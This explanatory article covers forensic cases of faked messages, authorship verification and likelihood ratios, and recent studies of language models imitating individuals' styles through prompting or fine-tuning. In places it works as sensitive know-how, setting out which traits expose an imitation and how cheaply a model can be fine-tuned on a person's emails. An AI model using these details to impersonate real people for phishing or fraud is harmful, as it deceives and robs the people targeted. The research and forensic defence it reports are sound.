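# Imitating a person's writing style for impersonation, phishing and cheating, and the defences against it

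## Writing style, its imitation and how it deceives

A person's writing style is the set of choices in words, grammar, punctuation and layout that recur in their writing. For example, one person signs off with three kisses, and another almost never uses commas in text messages. Style imitation means producing new text that resembles a particular person's writing. Much of it is harmless, but it has long been used to deceive. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) traces this history from medieval political forgeries through literary hoaxes to recent criminal cases. Dishonest uses today include posing as someone else, phishing (sending deceptive messages to obtain a click, a password, money or information) and handing in coursework that the student did not write. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce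 new text on request, have made imitation easier to attempt. However, several of the best-documented cases are older than these models, and the people involved wrote the text themselves.

### The Starbuck emails

In April 2010 Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie near Nottingham. Within a month he left for Amsterdam, and he spent the next 31 months travelling through 32 countries. Throughout that time, the NZ Herald reported, he emailed her family from her own account to make it seem that she was enjoying the trip. He knew her passwords because he had set up an online account for her. Her sister said the family had been "living with the illusion that she was alive" for nearly three years. Detectives found that Debbie's passport had expired and that money had moved from her account to his. They arrested him at Heathrow and found a confession on his laptop. He admitted the murder, and in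 May 2013 Nottingham Crown Court jailed him for 30 years, according to LCCSA's *Killer* (2013), a news item from a London solicitors' association.

Two forensic linguists, Tim Grant and Jack Grieve, examined the emails, and their finding about semicolons has become a standard example in the field. In the undisputed emails, Debbie used semicolons often and Jamie used few. The disputed emails had even more than Debbie's, so by count alone they looked more like hers than his. But a semicolon can serve several grammatical purposes, such as joining two complete sentences or separating the items of a long list, and the disputed emails used semicolons for the same purposes as Jamie did. Roemling and Grieve (2024), in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, conclude that he deliberately used more semicolons to pass as his wife but had not noticed the pattern in how she used them.

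An analyst who already believes that Jamie, the husband, is guilty might too easily treat an apparent match with Debbie as evidence against him. In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) describe how they tried to guard against this by having Grant control which texts Grieve saw, so that police expectations would influence Grieve's analysis less. They think such measures reduce the risk of bias but may never remove it.

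The semicolons probably contributed less to the deception than their fame suggests. The emails came from Debbie's real account and described a journey her husband really was taking. The imitation may have helped to prevent doubts for nearly three years, but nobody can say how long the family would have believed emails with ordinary punctuation.

### Three cases of text messages

Danielle Jones disappeared on 18 June 2001. Within hours someone sent two text messages from her phone, and the police suspected her uncle, Stuart Campbell. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard gave evidence that Danielle was unlikely to have written them. Grant, in *Txt 4n6*, calls this the first case of its type to reach the British courts. A jury convicted Campbell of her murder in December 2002. Jenny Nicholl disappeared on 30 June 2005, and messages kept coming from her phone too. Nicholl had tended to write "my" and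 "myself", but the later messages fitted the habits of her lover, David Hodgson, who tended to write "me" and "meself", as people in the north of England say the words. Coulthard set out this contrast and eight others, and put Hodgson in a small group of possible authors. Hodgson was convicted in February 2008.

Gupta and Ishihara write that the killers in both cases deliberately reproduced subtle cues of the victims' style. They may be right, but Coulthard's evidence was about places where the messages did not match that style, and a mismatch cannot show how hard the sender was trying to imitate it.

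The messages sent from Amanda Birks's phone are better documented because Grant, a paid expert for the prosecution, published nearly all of them with his analysis in *TXT 4N6*. On 17 January 2009 firefighters recovered her body from the attic bedroom of her home in Stoke-on-Trent. Her lungs held little or no carbon monoxide, so she had stopped breathing before the fire. Yet that afternoon and evening her husband, Christopher, and friends had received texts from her phone about the marriage and her plans for a quiet night in. Detectives had already noticed that the kisses at the end of the messages changed from "Xxx" to "X x".

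Grant wanted a method that depended less on what happened to catch an expert's eye. He listed every word form and texting habit in the couple's messages, 154 features in all. He dropped those that occurred fewer than ten times, and then kept only those that one spouse used in at least twice as many messages as the other. Eighteen survived. Some of the contrasts were total:

| Feature | Amanda's undisputed messages (165) | Christopher's (203) |
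|---|---|---|
| "ad" for "had" | 13 | 0 |
| "w" for "with" | 10 | 3 |
| "wiv" for "with" | 0 | 15 |
| "2" for "to", with no space after it | 0 | 58 |
| a comma anywhere | 5 | 87 |

The first disputed message that clearly departed from Amanda's habits and fitted Christopher's arrived at 12:39: "Am talkin wiv chris, am confused. Ur 2 young 4me." Of the sixteen later messages, eleven were also closer to Christopher's habits, two had none of the eighteen features, and three mixed the habits of both. Two of those three had "dont" without an apostrophe, which only Amanda wrote in the undisputed messages. Christopher may have been copying her, or it may have been chance, since Grant notes that anyone's texting varies. He concluded that Christopher was more likely than Amanda to have written the messages, but declined to call this an identification. Christopher Birks pleaded guilty just before his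 trial in November 2009 and received a life sentence with a minimum of nineteen years.

### Convincing a reader and passing a measurement

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, compare the four cases and observe that the messages fooled some recipients for a time but did not hold up under detailed linguistic analysis. An imitation can convince a reader and still fail linguistic analysis, so success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

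These cases are a biased sample, because all four killers came under suspicion for other reasons before linguists looked at the texts. A forgery that fooled both the family and the linguist, or one that nobody questioned, would not be on the list. Grant's survey of one English police force suggests that such checks are rare. Among 186 phones that officers seized over three months in 2007, they suspected in twelve cases that the owner had not sent every message, and they did not consult a linguist in any of them.

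Still, there is good reason to expect the gap. A forger copies what a reader would notice, such as an odd spelling, a favourite greeting or frequent semicolons, while a measurement can include features that neither of them notices. The classic example is function words, the small grammatical words such as "of", "the" and "but". In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Grant quotes Shlomo Argamon's view that their use is largely outside conscious control and so harder to fake. Grant and Nicci MacLeod have suggested that larger patterns, such as how someone organises a message or changes the subject, also give writers away. Disguise fails in the same way. Roemling and Grieve describe a ransom note whose author misspelt "can" as "kan", apparently to seem uneducated, but spelled harder words correctly. The author also wrote "devil strip", a phrase used mainly around Akron, Ohio,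 evidently without realising it was unusual, and this was the breakthrough in the case.

Measurements of style can be wrong. A count of semicolons alone would have wrongly suggested that Debbie was the author. Whether an imitation passes depends on the test, the features it measures and the amount of text. An imitation can also pass a test and still not fool a reader. For example, an email could match a woman's habits on every feature measured but fail to convince her sister because it gets the dog's name wrong.

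### Impersonation, personalisation and what makes a message believable

Impersonation means presenting a message as coming from a real person who did not send it, whether or not it imitates that person's style. A good imitation is not always enough to deceive the reader, nor is it always necessary. Suppose a stranger studies a manager's emails and writes one that her own deputy could not tell from hers, but sends it from an address that nobody in the office has seen before. Anyone who looks at the address has good reason to doubt the message. Now suppose a thief gets into the manager's real account and sends a clumsy line asking for an invoice to be paid today. The message hardly imitates her style, but it may well work, because the address is right and busy managers do write clumsy lines.

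Nicholas Metson used a method similar to the thief's after he murdered his wife, Holly Bramley, in Lincoln in March 2023. In the following days he messaged her friends from her Facebook account to make them think she was alive, according to The Star's *Husband who cut wife’s body into 200+ pieces jailed for life in UK* (2024). The article doesn't mention him copying her style, and using her account may have been enough to deceive her friends.

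Personalisation means fitting a message to its recipient using facts about them, such as their job title, their bank or the conference they attended last week. Style imitation instead copies how the supposed sender writes. A fraudster can do either without the other. Spear phishing, which is phishing written for one chosen recipient, is personalised by definition but may involve no imitation. In business email compromise, a fraudster emails in the name of an executive, colleague or supplier to request a payment or data, but often does not need to sound like them.

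Style is therefore one of several things that can make a message believable:

- the channel, meaning the account, phone number or address it comes from, and whether earlier genuine messages came the same way;
- the name on it, which costs nothing to fake, though it decides whose habits the reader will expect;
- the context, such as a trip that the family knows about or an invoice that really is due, together with any private facts the message contains;
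- the request, if there is one: how unusual it is, and how much the recipient would lose by granting it;
- the style.

Style matters most when other evidence of who wrote a message is weak and the reader knows the supposed writer well. The wife of David Lidgey, a missing man from the east of England, received messages from an unfamiliar mobile phone whose sender claimed to be him. She told the Wisbech Standard that she had thought they might be real because the sender knew personal things and had the family's numbers, and because "his writing style was very similar". The messages didn't come from a known account, so she could judge them only by their content and style. The police never identified the sender, so it is unclear whether anyone was imitating him, and her account doesn't show how much the style influenced her compared with the personal facts.

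Style is also harder to judge in a short message. One of the disputed Birks texts reads, in full, "I can try?" Almost anyone could have written that, so neither a friend nor a linguist could tell from its style who did. A correspondence that runs for years gives a forger more opportunities both to persuade and to make mistakes. In a single short message, style is probably useful mainly for raising doubt when a phrase jars, since a familiar phrase alone seldom settles who wrote it.

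A student might also have their own style imitated, by asking a friend or a language model for an essay that resembles their earlier work. The student submits the essay under their own name, through the usual channel, with a routine request for a mark. Only the implied claim about who wrote it is false, so most of the signs that expose a stranger's email don't help here, and style matters more. The student can also willingly provide writing samples, unlike the victims in the murder cases.

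### Measuring authorship: verification and the likelihood ratio

Authorship verification means deciding from style whether the person who wrote some known texts also wrote a questioned one. AI-text detectors are used to determine whether a machine wrote a text, which does not involve anyone's personal style. Verification assumes that the writer repeats certain choices from text to text and that those choices differ from other people's. Grant calls these assumptions consistency and distinctiveness. Some linguists also hold that every speaker has an idiolect, an individual version of the language. Grant argues that casework does not need so strong a theory, since in the Birks case it was enough that two particular people texted differently.

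That case was easier than most because the police had two candidates. In true verification, the text could be by the named author or by anyone else. Grant notes that no principled rule sets how different in style two texts must be to count as the work of different people, so researchers set the cut-off by experiment. Gupta and Ishihara used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures the distance between two lists. They tested it on product reviews of about 700 words each, with 2,144 pairs by the same reviewer and as many by different reviewers. The average distance was 0.20 for the same reviewer and 0.37 for different ones, and a cut-off of about 0.26 separated the two groups best. Because the groups overlap, any cut-off will accept some texts by other people and reject some genuine ones. The share of genuine texts that a test wrongly flags is its false positive rate.

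A bare yes or no also hides how strong the evidence is. Forensic scientists increasingly prefer the likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more probable the observed features are if one author wrote both texts than if different authors did:

likelihood ratio = Pr(features, if the same author) ÷ Pr(features, if different authors)

The Birks figures give a small example, though Grant did not do this calculation himself. Take one disputed message that contains a comma, and ask whether its author was also the author of Christopher's known messages or was Amanda. Of Christopher's 203 undisputed messages 87 had a comma, or 43 per cent. Of Amanda's 165, five did, or 3 per cent. The ratio is 0.43 ÷ 0.03, about 14. This is not yet the chance that Christopher wrote the message. For that one needs the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looked at the comma. Suppose that the other evidence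 made Amanda twice as likely to be the sender, which is odds of 1 to 2 for Christopher:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = 0.5 × 14 = 7

The odds are now 7 to 1 that Christopher sent it, a probability of about 88 per cent. If the message had contained no comma, the likelihood ratio would have been about 0.6, which is only weak evidence that Amanda sent it, because both of them often wrote without commas. In court, the linguist provides the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury sets the prior odds because they have heard the rest of the case.

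The ratios for different features can be multiplied together only if the features are independent, and habits of style often occur together. Someone who writes "4me" will probably write "2me" as well, and multiplying the two ratios would count one habit twice. Grant gives the difficulty of showing independence as one reason for caution about such calculations in language cases. Another reason is that when the alternative author could be anyone, the lower half of the ratio needs figures for how common a feature is among people in general, because a match on a common habit carries little weight. In *Stylistic variation within genre conventions in the Enron email corpus*, Wright (2013) picked out greetings and farewells that distinguished four employees of the energy company Enron, then checked them against the emails of 126 authors and found that some remained distinctive.

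The denominator of the likelihood ratio is normally calculated as if the other author wrote in their own style. If that author was copying, the copied feature is probable whichever of the two wrote the text, so its ratio falls towards 1. Once someone suspects that Jamie was counting Debbie's semicolons, the number of semicolons in an email is almost worthless as evidence that she wrote it. The way she uses them grammatically is still useful evidence as long as Jamie has not noticed it.

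Tests of machine imitation commonly use this method. Zeng and Nini, for example, take the logarithm of the ratio, so a score above zero favours the same author and a score below zero favours a different one. An imitation that scores above zero has fooled the system, even if it might not fool a human reader.

### Imitation by language model

A language model can imitate a person's style in two main ways. In prompting, the user gives the model an instruction and samples of the person's writing, and the model itself does not change. Researchers call this one-shot prompting when there is one sample and few-shot prompting when there are a handful. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen texts, here the person's writing, and it changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. The model then tends to write like that person without being given samples each time.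 Zeng and Nini think an ordinary wrongdoer is more likely to use prompting, because fine-tuning takes substantial data and resources. Some wrongdoers could get plenty of samples easily. A man with his wife's email password, as Jamie Starbuck had, could copy years of her messages. Gupta and Ishihara cite studies in which human readers failed to detect a model's imitation of an individual, but whether such imitations can fool verification systems is still disputed.

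## Tests of whether a prompted AI model can pass for an ordinary person

A language model can imitate Charles Dickens using what it learned about him in training, but it has probably never seen the emails of an accounts clerk in Leeds, so it has to pick up her style from samples the user supplies. Most fraud depends on imitating people like the clerk, which researchers have only recently begun to test. Thompson and Ishihara (2025), in *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime*, gave ChatGPT sample texts by 50 Amazon reviewers and found that it had difficulty reproducing their styles. According to Zeng and Nini, ChatGPT kept reverting to its own hyperbolic vocabulary.

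### A hundred Amazon reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara ran a larger version of this test in December 2025 and January 2026, with six newer models. From 2,144 people who had each written at least six reviews, they chose the 100 whose own reviews were most consistent in style, because someone who writes differently every time gives an imitator no clear target. They randomly divided six reviews by each person into two sets of three. A model saw one set, about 2,100 words, and had to write a new review in the same style about a kind of product that none of the three covered. It got minimal instructions for half of the reviews, and for the other half it was told to pay attention to things like sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and not to copy. Each model wrote four reviews per person, which made 400 per model and 2,400 in all.

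They scored the results with the program and cut-off that they had already tried out on human reviews:

1. The program, LUAR, turned each review into its list of numbers, or embedding. Its developers had trained it on Reddit posts to give similar lists to texts by the same user.
2. The researchers treated each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and took the angle between two arrows. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of that angle. It is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles.
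3. They calculated how far the generated review was from the reviews that the model had seen.
4. If the distance was below the cut-off, 0.2648, they counted the imitation as a success.

The cut-off corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees. The measure works well on human writing. Given one pair of reviews by the same person and one pair by different people, it places the same-person pair closer together 96 per cent of the time. But nobody knows what any single number in the list represents, so a success shows only that the review meets LUAR's cut-off.

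| Model | Success, minimal instructions | Success, detailed instructions | Success overall | Sentences identical to one in the samples (minimal / detailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34 / 47 |

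On average, the reviews by both GPT models, DeepSeek and Grok were further from the target reviewer's style than two randomly paired reviewers are from each other. Claude's were about as far from it as a random reviewer's. This is probably because each model has its own style, which three sample reviews do not override. Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to attribute each review to a human or to one of the six models. It was right about 87 per cent of the time and recognised more than 95 per cent of the human reviews. The word "great" was the second most useful clue to human authorship.

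### Copying and imitation

There is reason to doubt Gemini's 32.5 per cent, the only apparent success, because the model reused many sentences from the samples (see the last column of the table). With minimal instructions, its 200 reviews contained 743 sentences identical to sentences in the samples, nearly four per review. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 exact matches in total between the two sets of each person's own reviews, even though they compared more pairs of reviews. When told not to copy, Gemini still reused 690 sentences.

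Some of these were general remarks that would fit any product, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". In other cases Gemini changed only a few words. It repeated one reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", with "the developers" in place of "fitbit". A copied sentence is already in the author's style, so LUAR cannot distinguish copying from imitation. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying largely explains Gemini's lead, and recommend that any test of imitation also check for overlap with the samples. They did not score the reviews again without the copied sentences, so it is unclear how much of the 32.5 per cent would remain. Claude's few successes look more like real imitation because it copied so little.

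Copying may still fool a victim, because sentences a person really wrote will sound like that person. But product reviews are unusually well suited to copying, since many of their sentences can be moved from one product to another. An email asking a colleague to send money to a new account needs at least one sentence that its supposed author never wrote, and copying helps least with that sentence. Copying also leaves evidence, because an investigator who has the person's earlier messages can search them for identical sentences.

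An imitator can also repeat an author's phrases too rarely. People reuse their favourite phrases, which is why the human reviews contained some exact matches, but most of the other models repeated the author's phrases less than the author did. An instruction not to copy may therefore have made some imitations less convincing.

### Which writers are easier to imitate

Gupta and Ishihara found that the more alike a person's six reviews were, the closer the models' imitations came. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.37 and 0.45 for the two GPT models and Grok (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). DeepSeek was the only model for which the relation was too weak to rule out chance. How far a person's style was from other people's had almost no relation to how closely the models imitated it. Writing about a similar subject helped only Gemini,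 which fits with its copying.

Models may seem better at imitating consistent writers partly because of how similarity is measured. If someone's reviews differ widely from one another, no single text can be close to all of them, so even a genuine new review by that person would score poorly. The researchers used separate similarity measures to avoid this kind of circularity when they tested the effect of subject matter, but not when they tested consistency. The finding is still plausible, since a model is more likely to pick up a habit that appears in all three samples.

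If this is right, the success rates in the table are probably too high for people in general, because all 100 reviewers were unusually consistent. It would also mean that someone who sends nearly the same email every week is easier to impersonate than a colleague with a more colourful but less predictable style.

### Rewritten emails, texts and tweets

Zeng and Nini tested kinds of writing that criminals are more likely to fake than product reviews: emails by Enron employees, text and chat messages, and tweets from the UK. They used one model, GPT-4o, which was already old when their paper appeared in March 2026. For each kind of writing, they picked one text by an uninvolved author and had the model rewrite it in each target's style. This kept the content the same, so differences in score had to come from the style, but each set of results depends on a single original text.

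The study tested four kinds of prompt. The first was a one-sentence request. The second had the model write its own instructions before starting. The third gave it the role of a style expert and a list of features to attend to. The fourth had it produce several plans and drafts and vote on the best. The more elaborate prompts helped little, and none was consistently better than the one-sentence request.

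Six verification methods then scored the results. Three of them use counts that a person can inspect. N-gram tracing, for example, looks for short runs of characters that the questioned text shares with the known ones, and LambdaG compares grammatical habits after hiding the words that carry the subject matter. The other three, including LUAR, are neural networks. Nearly all the average scores were below zero, which indicates a different author. The neural network AdHominem came closest to a wrong answer, with scores near zero that supported neither conclusion. The evidence for a different author was strongest for the tweets and weakest for the emails.

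Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected ordinary texts by other people, which is surprising because an imitation is supposed to be more like the target's writing. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69 per cent higher for GPT-4o's imitations than for genuine emails by other employees, and n-gram tracing's was 40 per cent higher. LUAR's figure is so large partly because the method often failed to tell two employees apart. Its rate for imitations cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must have correctly rejected at most 59 per cent of the genuine emails by other people (100 ÷ 1.69).

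Zeng and Nini think that the reason is variety. They compared the imitations with the targets' own writing in three ways:

- the share of words in a text that are different from one another. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its share is 0.8;
- entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its choices over many words and lower when a few words dominate;
- the size of the file after compression, since a repetitive text shrinks more.

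GPT-4o's texts were more varied than the human ones on all three measures, for every kind of writing and prompt. People reuse the same phrases, and n-gram tracing relies on these repetitions, so a text that lacks them stands out. This explanation fits n-gram tracing well but is more of a guess for the neural networks, because nobody can see directly what they respond to. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and a similar network, STAR, may be detecting machine writing, although nobody intended them to. By contrast, LambdaG, which looks only at grammar, did slightly worse on imitations than on ordinary texts.

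This also matters for the Amazon test, which used LUAR to judge the texts. GPT 5.2's score of 0 per cent may mean that it did not reproduce the reviewer's habits, or that it reproduced some of them and LUAR rejected the text for sounding like a machine.

A verifier that reacts to machine style could also reject genuine messages from the many people who now ask a model to tidy up their writing. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite personal stories, then tried to match each rewritten story to its original by style. It succeeded for 14.3 per cent of the stories rewritten by GPT-5.4, 1.7 per cent of those by Claude Sonnet and 1.0 per cent of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.3 per cent expected by chance. The models had not been asked to preserve anyone's style, so the results are little evidence of how well they can imitate a person. But they suggest that a genuine email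 from your manager that a model has rewritten can fail a style check against her old ones.

### Why another test found email easy

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite for email. They tested six models on the work of 400 writers: journalists, Enron employees, bloggers and Reddit users. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of a sixth text, and had to write that sixth text in the person's style. One kind of program judged whether the generated text and the real one had the same author. Another had to name the author from a list of 50 to 150 people, and its answer counted as correct if the right person was among its first five guesses. The researchers also ran four of the models without samples, and the table gives the range of results for those four.

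| Kind of writing | Judged to be by the same author: with samples | Without samples | Right author in first five guesses: with samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% | 87–93% | 84–88% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% | 56–62% | 27–29% |
| Forum posts | 56–66% | 49–57% | 26–36% | 19% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% | 38–44% | 16–20% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured writing such as news and email but struggle with informal writing. Their results for models given no writing samples complicate that conclusion. The program still attributed about 85 per cent of these models' emails and 93 per cent of their news articles to the target author. A model that has seen none of the author's writing cannot be imitating it, so most of the apparent success must come from something else. The most likely explanation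 is content, since the generated text covers the same events as the real text, and the researchers note that journalists tend to have their own subjects.

The improvement from adding the samples is a better guide to how well the models imitate a person. The samples add almost nothing for news. For email, they add about 11 percentage points on the first measure and raise the second from roughly 28 to 60 per cent, which is fair evidence that the models picked up something personal from five emails. The second measure also more than doubles for blogs, though from a lower base.

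Another measure ranks the types of writing quite differently. It compares countable features, such as punctuation and types of word, with a profile of each author. In a follow-up on a smaller set of texts, the imitated blogs matched the right author's profile 83 per cent of the time, the emails 72 per cent and the news articles 60 per cent. Whether formal writing is easier to imitate therefore depends a good deal on who or what is judging.

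*PersonalBench* (2026), a test with 50 authors and 1,000 generated texts, found that carelessly made summaries carried over some of the author's voice as well as the subject. This raised the share of texts judged to be by the author by 28 percentage points, even without any attempt at imitation.

The difference in content probably explains most of the conflict between Wang and colleagues' results and those of Zeng and Nini, who also used GPT-4o and Enron emails. Zeng and Nini had the model rewrite a stranger's email, and for the count-based methods they masked the words that reveal the topic. Wang and colleagues had it write about the same things the target had written about, and left those words in. Which test is closer to a real case depends on what the impersonator knows. Christopher Birks knew what his wife would be texting about, but an outsider who has found a few of a manager's emails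 online may know much less.

The same text could pass one test and fail another. The verification program accepted 96 per cent of GPT-4o's imitation emails as the author's, but GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, classified only 17 per cent of them as human-written. Giving the models more samples, up to ten, made little difference to any score.

All of these experiments used fairly simple prompting. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin et al., 2025) reported that more strategic attacks on a verification system had impersonation success rates of up to 78 per cent.

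### Readers who know the person

None of the three main studies asked people whether the imitations were convincing. Gupta and Ishihara think deceiving people may be considerably easier than passing verification. A few other researchers have tried to measure how well imitations deceive people, mostly on a small scale.

Models can already pass as a human, which is a different task from passing as a particular human. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes experiments in which people often could not tell advanced models from other people in conversation. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) compared the two tasks directly by showing judges one person's real replies alongside simulated ones. Five strangers chose some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real ones, while seven acquaintances of the person chose the real replies most. Twelve judges are far too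 few to give a reliable rate, but strangers would be expected to do worse because they don't know how the person writes.

The best evidence comes from *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), in which 114 people chatted by text for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The prompted models had an example of the person's chats, 15 to 38 messages long, and could look up facts from that person's message history. Participants took GPT-4o for the real person in 5 per cent of conversations, OpenAI's o1 in 12.5 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25 per cent. The best model trained on the person's own messages reached 44 per cent. Participants recognised the real person as real in only 71 per cent of conversations.

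The prompted models were recognisable mostly by their tone. GPT-4o and o1 wrote polished, professional replies with only traces of the person's habits. Claude was better at abbreviations, casual phrasing and emoji, but all three were too enthusiastic.

The conditions made it hard to fool the participants, who were mostly computer science students. They knew that they might be talking to a machine, were doing so in nearly three quarters of the conversations, and learned the answer after each one. In ordinary life, people hardly consider that a machine might have written to them. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026), from the University of Michigan, describes an experiment by Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague in which more than 1,300 Americans judged AI-written messages such as an emailed apology. Those who were told nothing about the source assumed that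 a person had written them. This suggests that 25 per cent is too low an estimate for recipients who have no reason to be suspicious, although the experiment doesn't give a success rate for impersonation because the messages did not imitate anyone the participants knew.

Shi and colleagues also give some idea of how much style contributes to these judgements. Some of their conversations were about impersonal topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where participants had little besides style to go on, and others were about personal matters, such as a favourite holiday. On a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human), the real people averaged 4.4 on the impersonal topics and 5.1 on the personal ones. Participants who had to rely mostly on style were therefore only slightly inclined to think a real person was human, and shared facts helped. The questions that most reliably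 exposed the models were also about facts, such as where the other person was at that moment or what had just happened in the news. A model that can search the web would now answer questions about the news better.

Participants who often texted with the person being imitated were better at spotting the imitation. Siblings and close friends who seldom texted each other struggled, since people can know someone very well and still know little about how they type.

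People may not be good judges of their own style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) had participants edit AI-written text until it sounded like them. They could be satisfied with text that still contained marks of the model's style that they had overlooked or thought unimportant. An impersonator who corrects a model's draft might leave the same marks, though he might also remove the excess enthusiasm that gave the prompted models away. None of the experiments above tested a person and a model together, though a careful fraudster would probably work that way.

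### Newer models and shorter messages

Gupta and Ishihara call their results a snapshot, and companies had released stronger models before the paper appeared in November 2026. Zeng and Nini, Wang and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues used even older models. *Who are you?* (2026), also from November, proposes a "Personal Imitation Game", in which a questioner has to tell a real person from a chat program built to imitate them, but its trial is only a proof of concept.

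Newer models may not fail in the same way. A model that followed the instruction not to copy, and noticed which phrases a person tends to repeat, would avoid two of the faults described above. But general progress has not so far made models able to pass for a particular person. GPT 5.2 is far more capable than the versions of ChatGPT that Thompson and Ishihara tested, and it still passed for none of the 100 reviewers. Companies train their models to be clear, polite and helpful to everybody, which may make it harder for them to sound like one particular person.

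The length of the texts is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to fraud. The Amazon reviews had about 700 words each. Zeng and Nini joined many tweets together to make test samples of 500 words or punctuation marks, and compared these with 2,000 by the target. They also removed emoji from the messages and tweets, and their version of the emails had no greetings, closings or signatures. This makes sense for measuring deeper linguistic habits, but greetings and emoji are among the first things a friend would notice, and they are easy to copy. A fraudulent message may consist of a greeting, one request and a name, so a model has few chances to make a mistake.

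## Models fine-tuned on one person's writing

The prompted models kept reverting to their own polished, enthusiastic style. Fine-tuning addresses this by making the person's writing habits the model's default. In *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) argue that fraudsters, bullies and cheating students can now imitate private individuals convincingly. They make five claims: a model needs little of the person's writing, training is cheap, the results are believable, AI-text detectors miss them, and model companies' safeguards do not prevent this kind of imitation. Most of their evidence for the first three claims comes from Panza, an email assistant they built with colleagues.

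### How much writing and money it takes

In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on a person's emails. For each email, they had a model write an instruction that could have led to it, such as a request to arrange a meeting on Wednesday. They then trained the model to produce the real email from the instruction. After that, it could turn a new instruction into an email in the person's style.

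Researchers trained models on 25 to 150 emails from each of seven people and scored the generated emails with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a generated email shares with the real one, and MAUVE, which measures how similar the generated emails are to the real ones as a group. With 25 emails, the models reached about 90 per cent of the BLEU score and 85 per cent of the MAUVE score of a model trained on everything available from that person. BLEU scores levelled off at 75 to 100 emails, and MAUVE scores levelled off later.

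The claim that about 75 emails are enough depends heavily on BLEU, which hardly measures style. When tested on any one person's emails, all the models had essentially the same BLEU score, regardless of whose emails they were trained on. Only their MAUVE scores differed. The comparison with "everything available" also favours the claim, since three of the seven people had fewer than 170 emails to train on. Iofinova and colleagues write that current measures make it hard to estimate how much text a convincing imitation needs.

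Tests with human judges suggest that imitation keeps improving with more training text. In the chat experiment by Shi and colleagues, participants mistook Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, for the real person in 25 per cent of conversations when it was trained on 500 examples of that person's messages. This rose to 35 per cent with 4,000 examples and 44 per cent with the full history. Five hundred examples were enough to match the best prompted model, but someone with only a few dozen leaked emails is unlikely to reach 44 per cent.

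The claim about cost is better supported. Iofinova and colleagues estimate that training takes a few hours on a graphics card costing about $1,200, and a free online service can also be used. Shi and colleagues spent less than $5 on computing. Newer methods may need even less computation. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), Zhang, Ni and colleagues estimate how training would change a model's choice of each next word and apply that change directly, without altering the model's parameters. Their results came close to those of fine-tuning, with less than 7 per cent of the computation. However, they tested the method only on headlines, paper titles and tweets, and scored the output by word overlap, so it may not be good enough to deceive anyone.

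Getting hold of someone's private emails has probably always been a bigger obstacle than money. But Iofinova and colleagues point out that ransomware gangs have leaked such correspondence, and anyone who regularly exchanges emails with a person already has many of their emails.

### Whether acquaintances believe the result

Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed people emails in the name of someone they knew, told them that a computer had written some, and asked which seemed suspicious. The results cover five authors, with 25 emails of each kind:

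| Source of the emails | Judged suspicious |
|---|---|
| The real author | 6 of 25 |
| Model trained on most of the author's emails | 7 of 25 |
| Model trained on 75 emails | 8 of 25 |
| Same model without training | 16 of 25 |

Training clearly helped, but the test is too small to show that the imitations were as believable as the real emails. The results also varied between authors. With the model trained on most of the author's emails, all five imitations of one author aroused suspicion, but none of the imitations of two others did. The researchers also based each generated email on a real one, so its content was something the author had wanted to say, unlike a fraudster's request.

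Iofinova and colleagues generated some fraudulent messages but did not test them on readers. They trained models on the emails of two Enron employees, Jeff and Kay, and had each model write a message asking a friend for money to replace a broken phone. The imitation of Jeff is short and blunt, like his real emails. In the imitation of Kay, she says she can afford only a beeper, which would puzzle a friend today because beepers are outdated.

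For the *Individual Turing Test*, researchers fine-tuned a small model on one volunteer's private messages, more than 72,000 over ten years. Acquaintances compared the volunteer's real replies with simulated ones, some of them from this model, and chose the real ones most often. Fine-tuning captured the tone and brevity of everyday chat, while looking up old messages worked better for questions about opinions. Combining the two worked best. Shi and colleagues found a similar division. Giving their fine-tuned model access to facts from the person's life raised its rating on personal topics from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7, but lowered it slightly on impersonal ones, partly because the model sometimes forced those facts into the conversation. Their fine-tuned models also tended to change the subject abruptly, more so than the prompted models.

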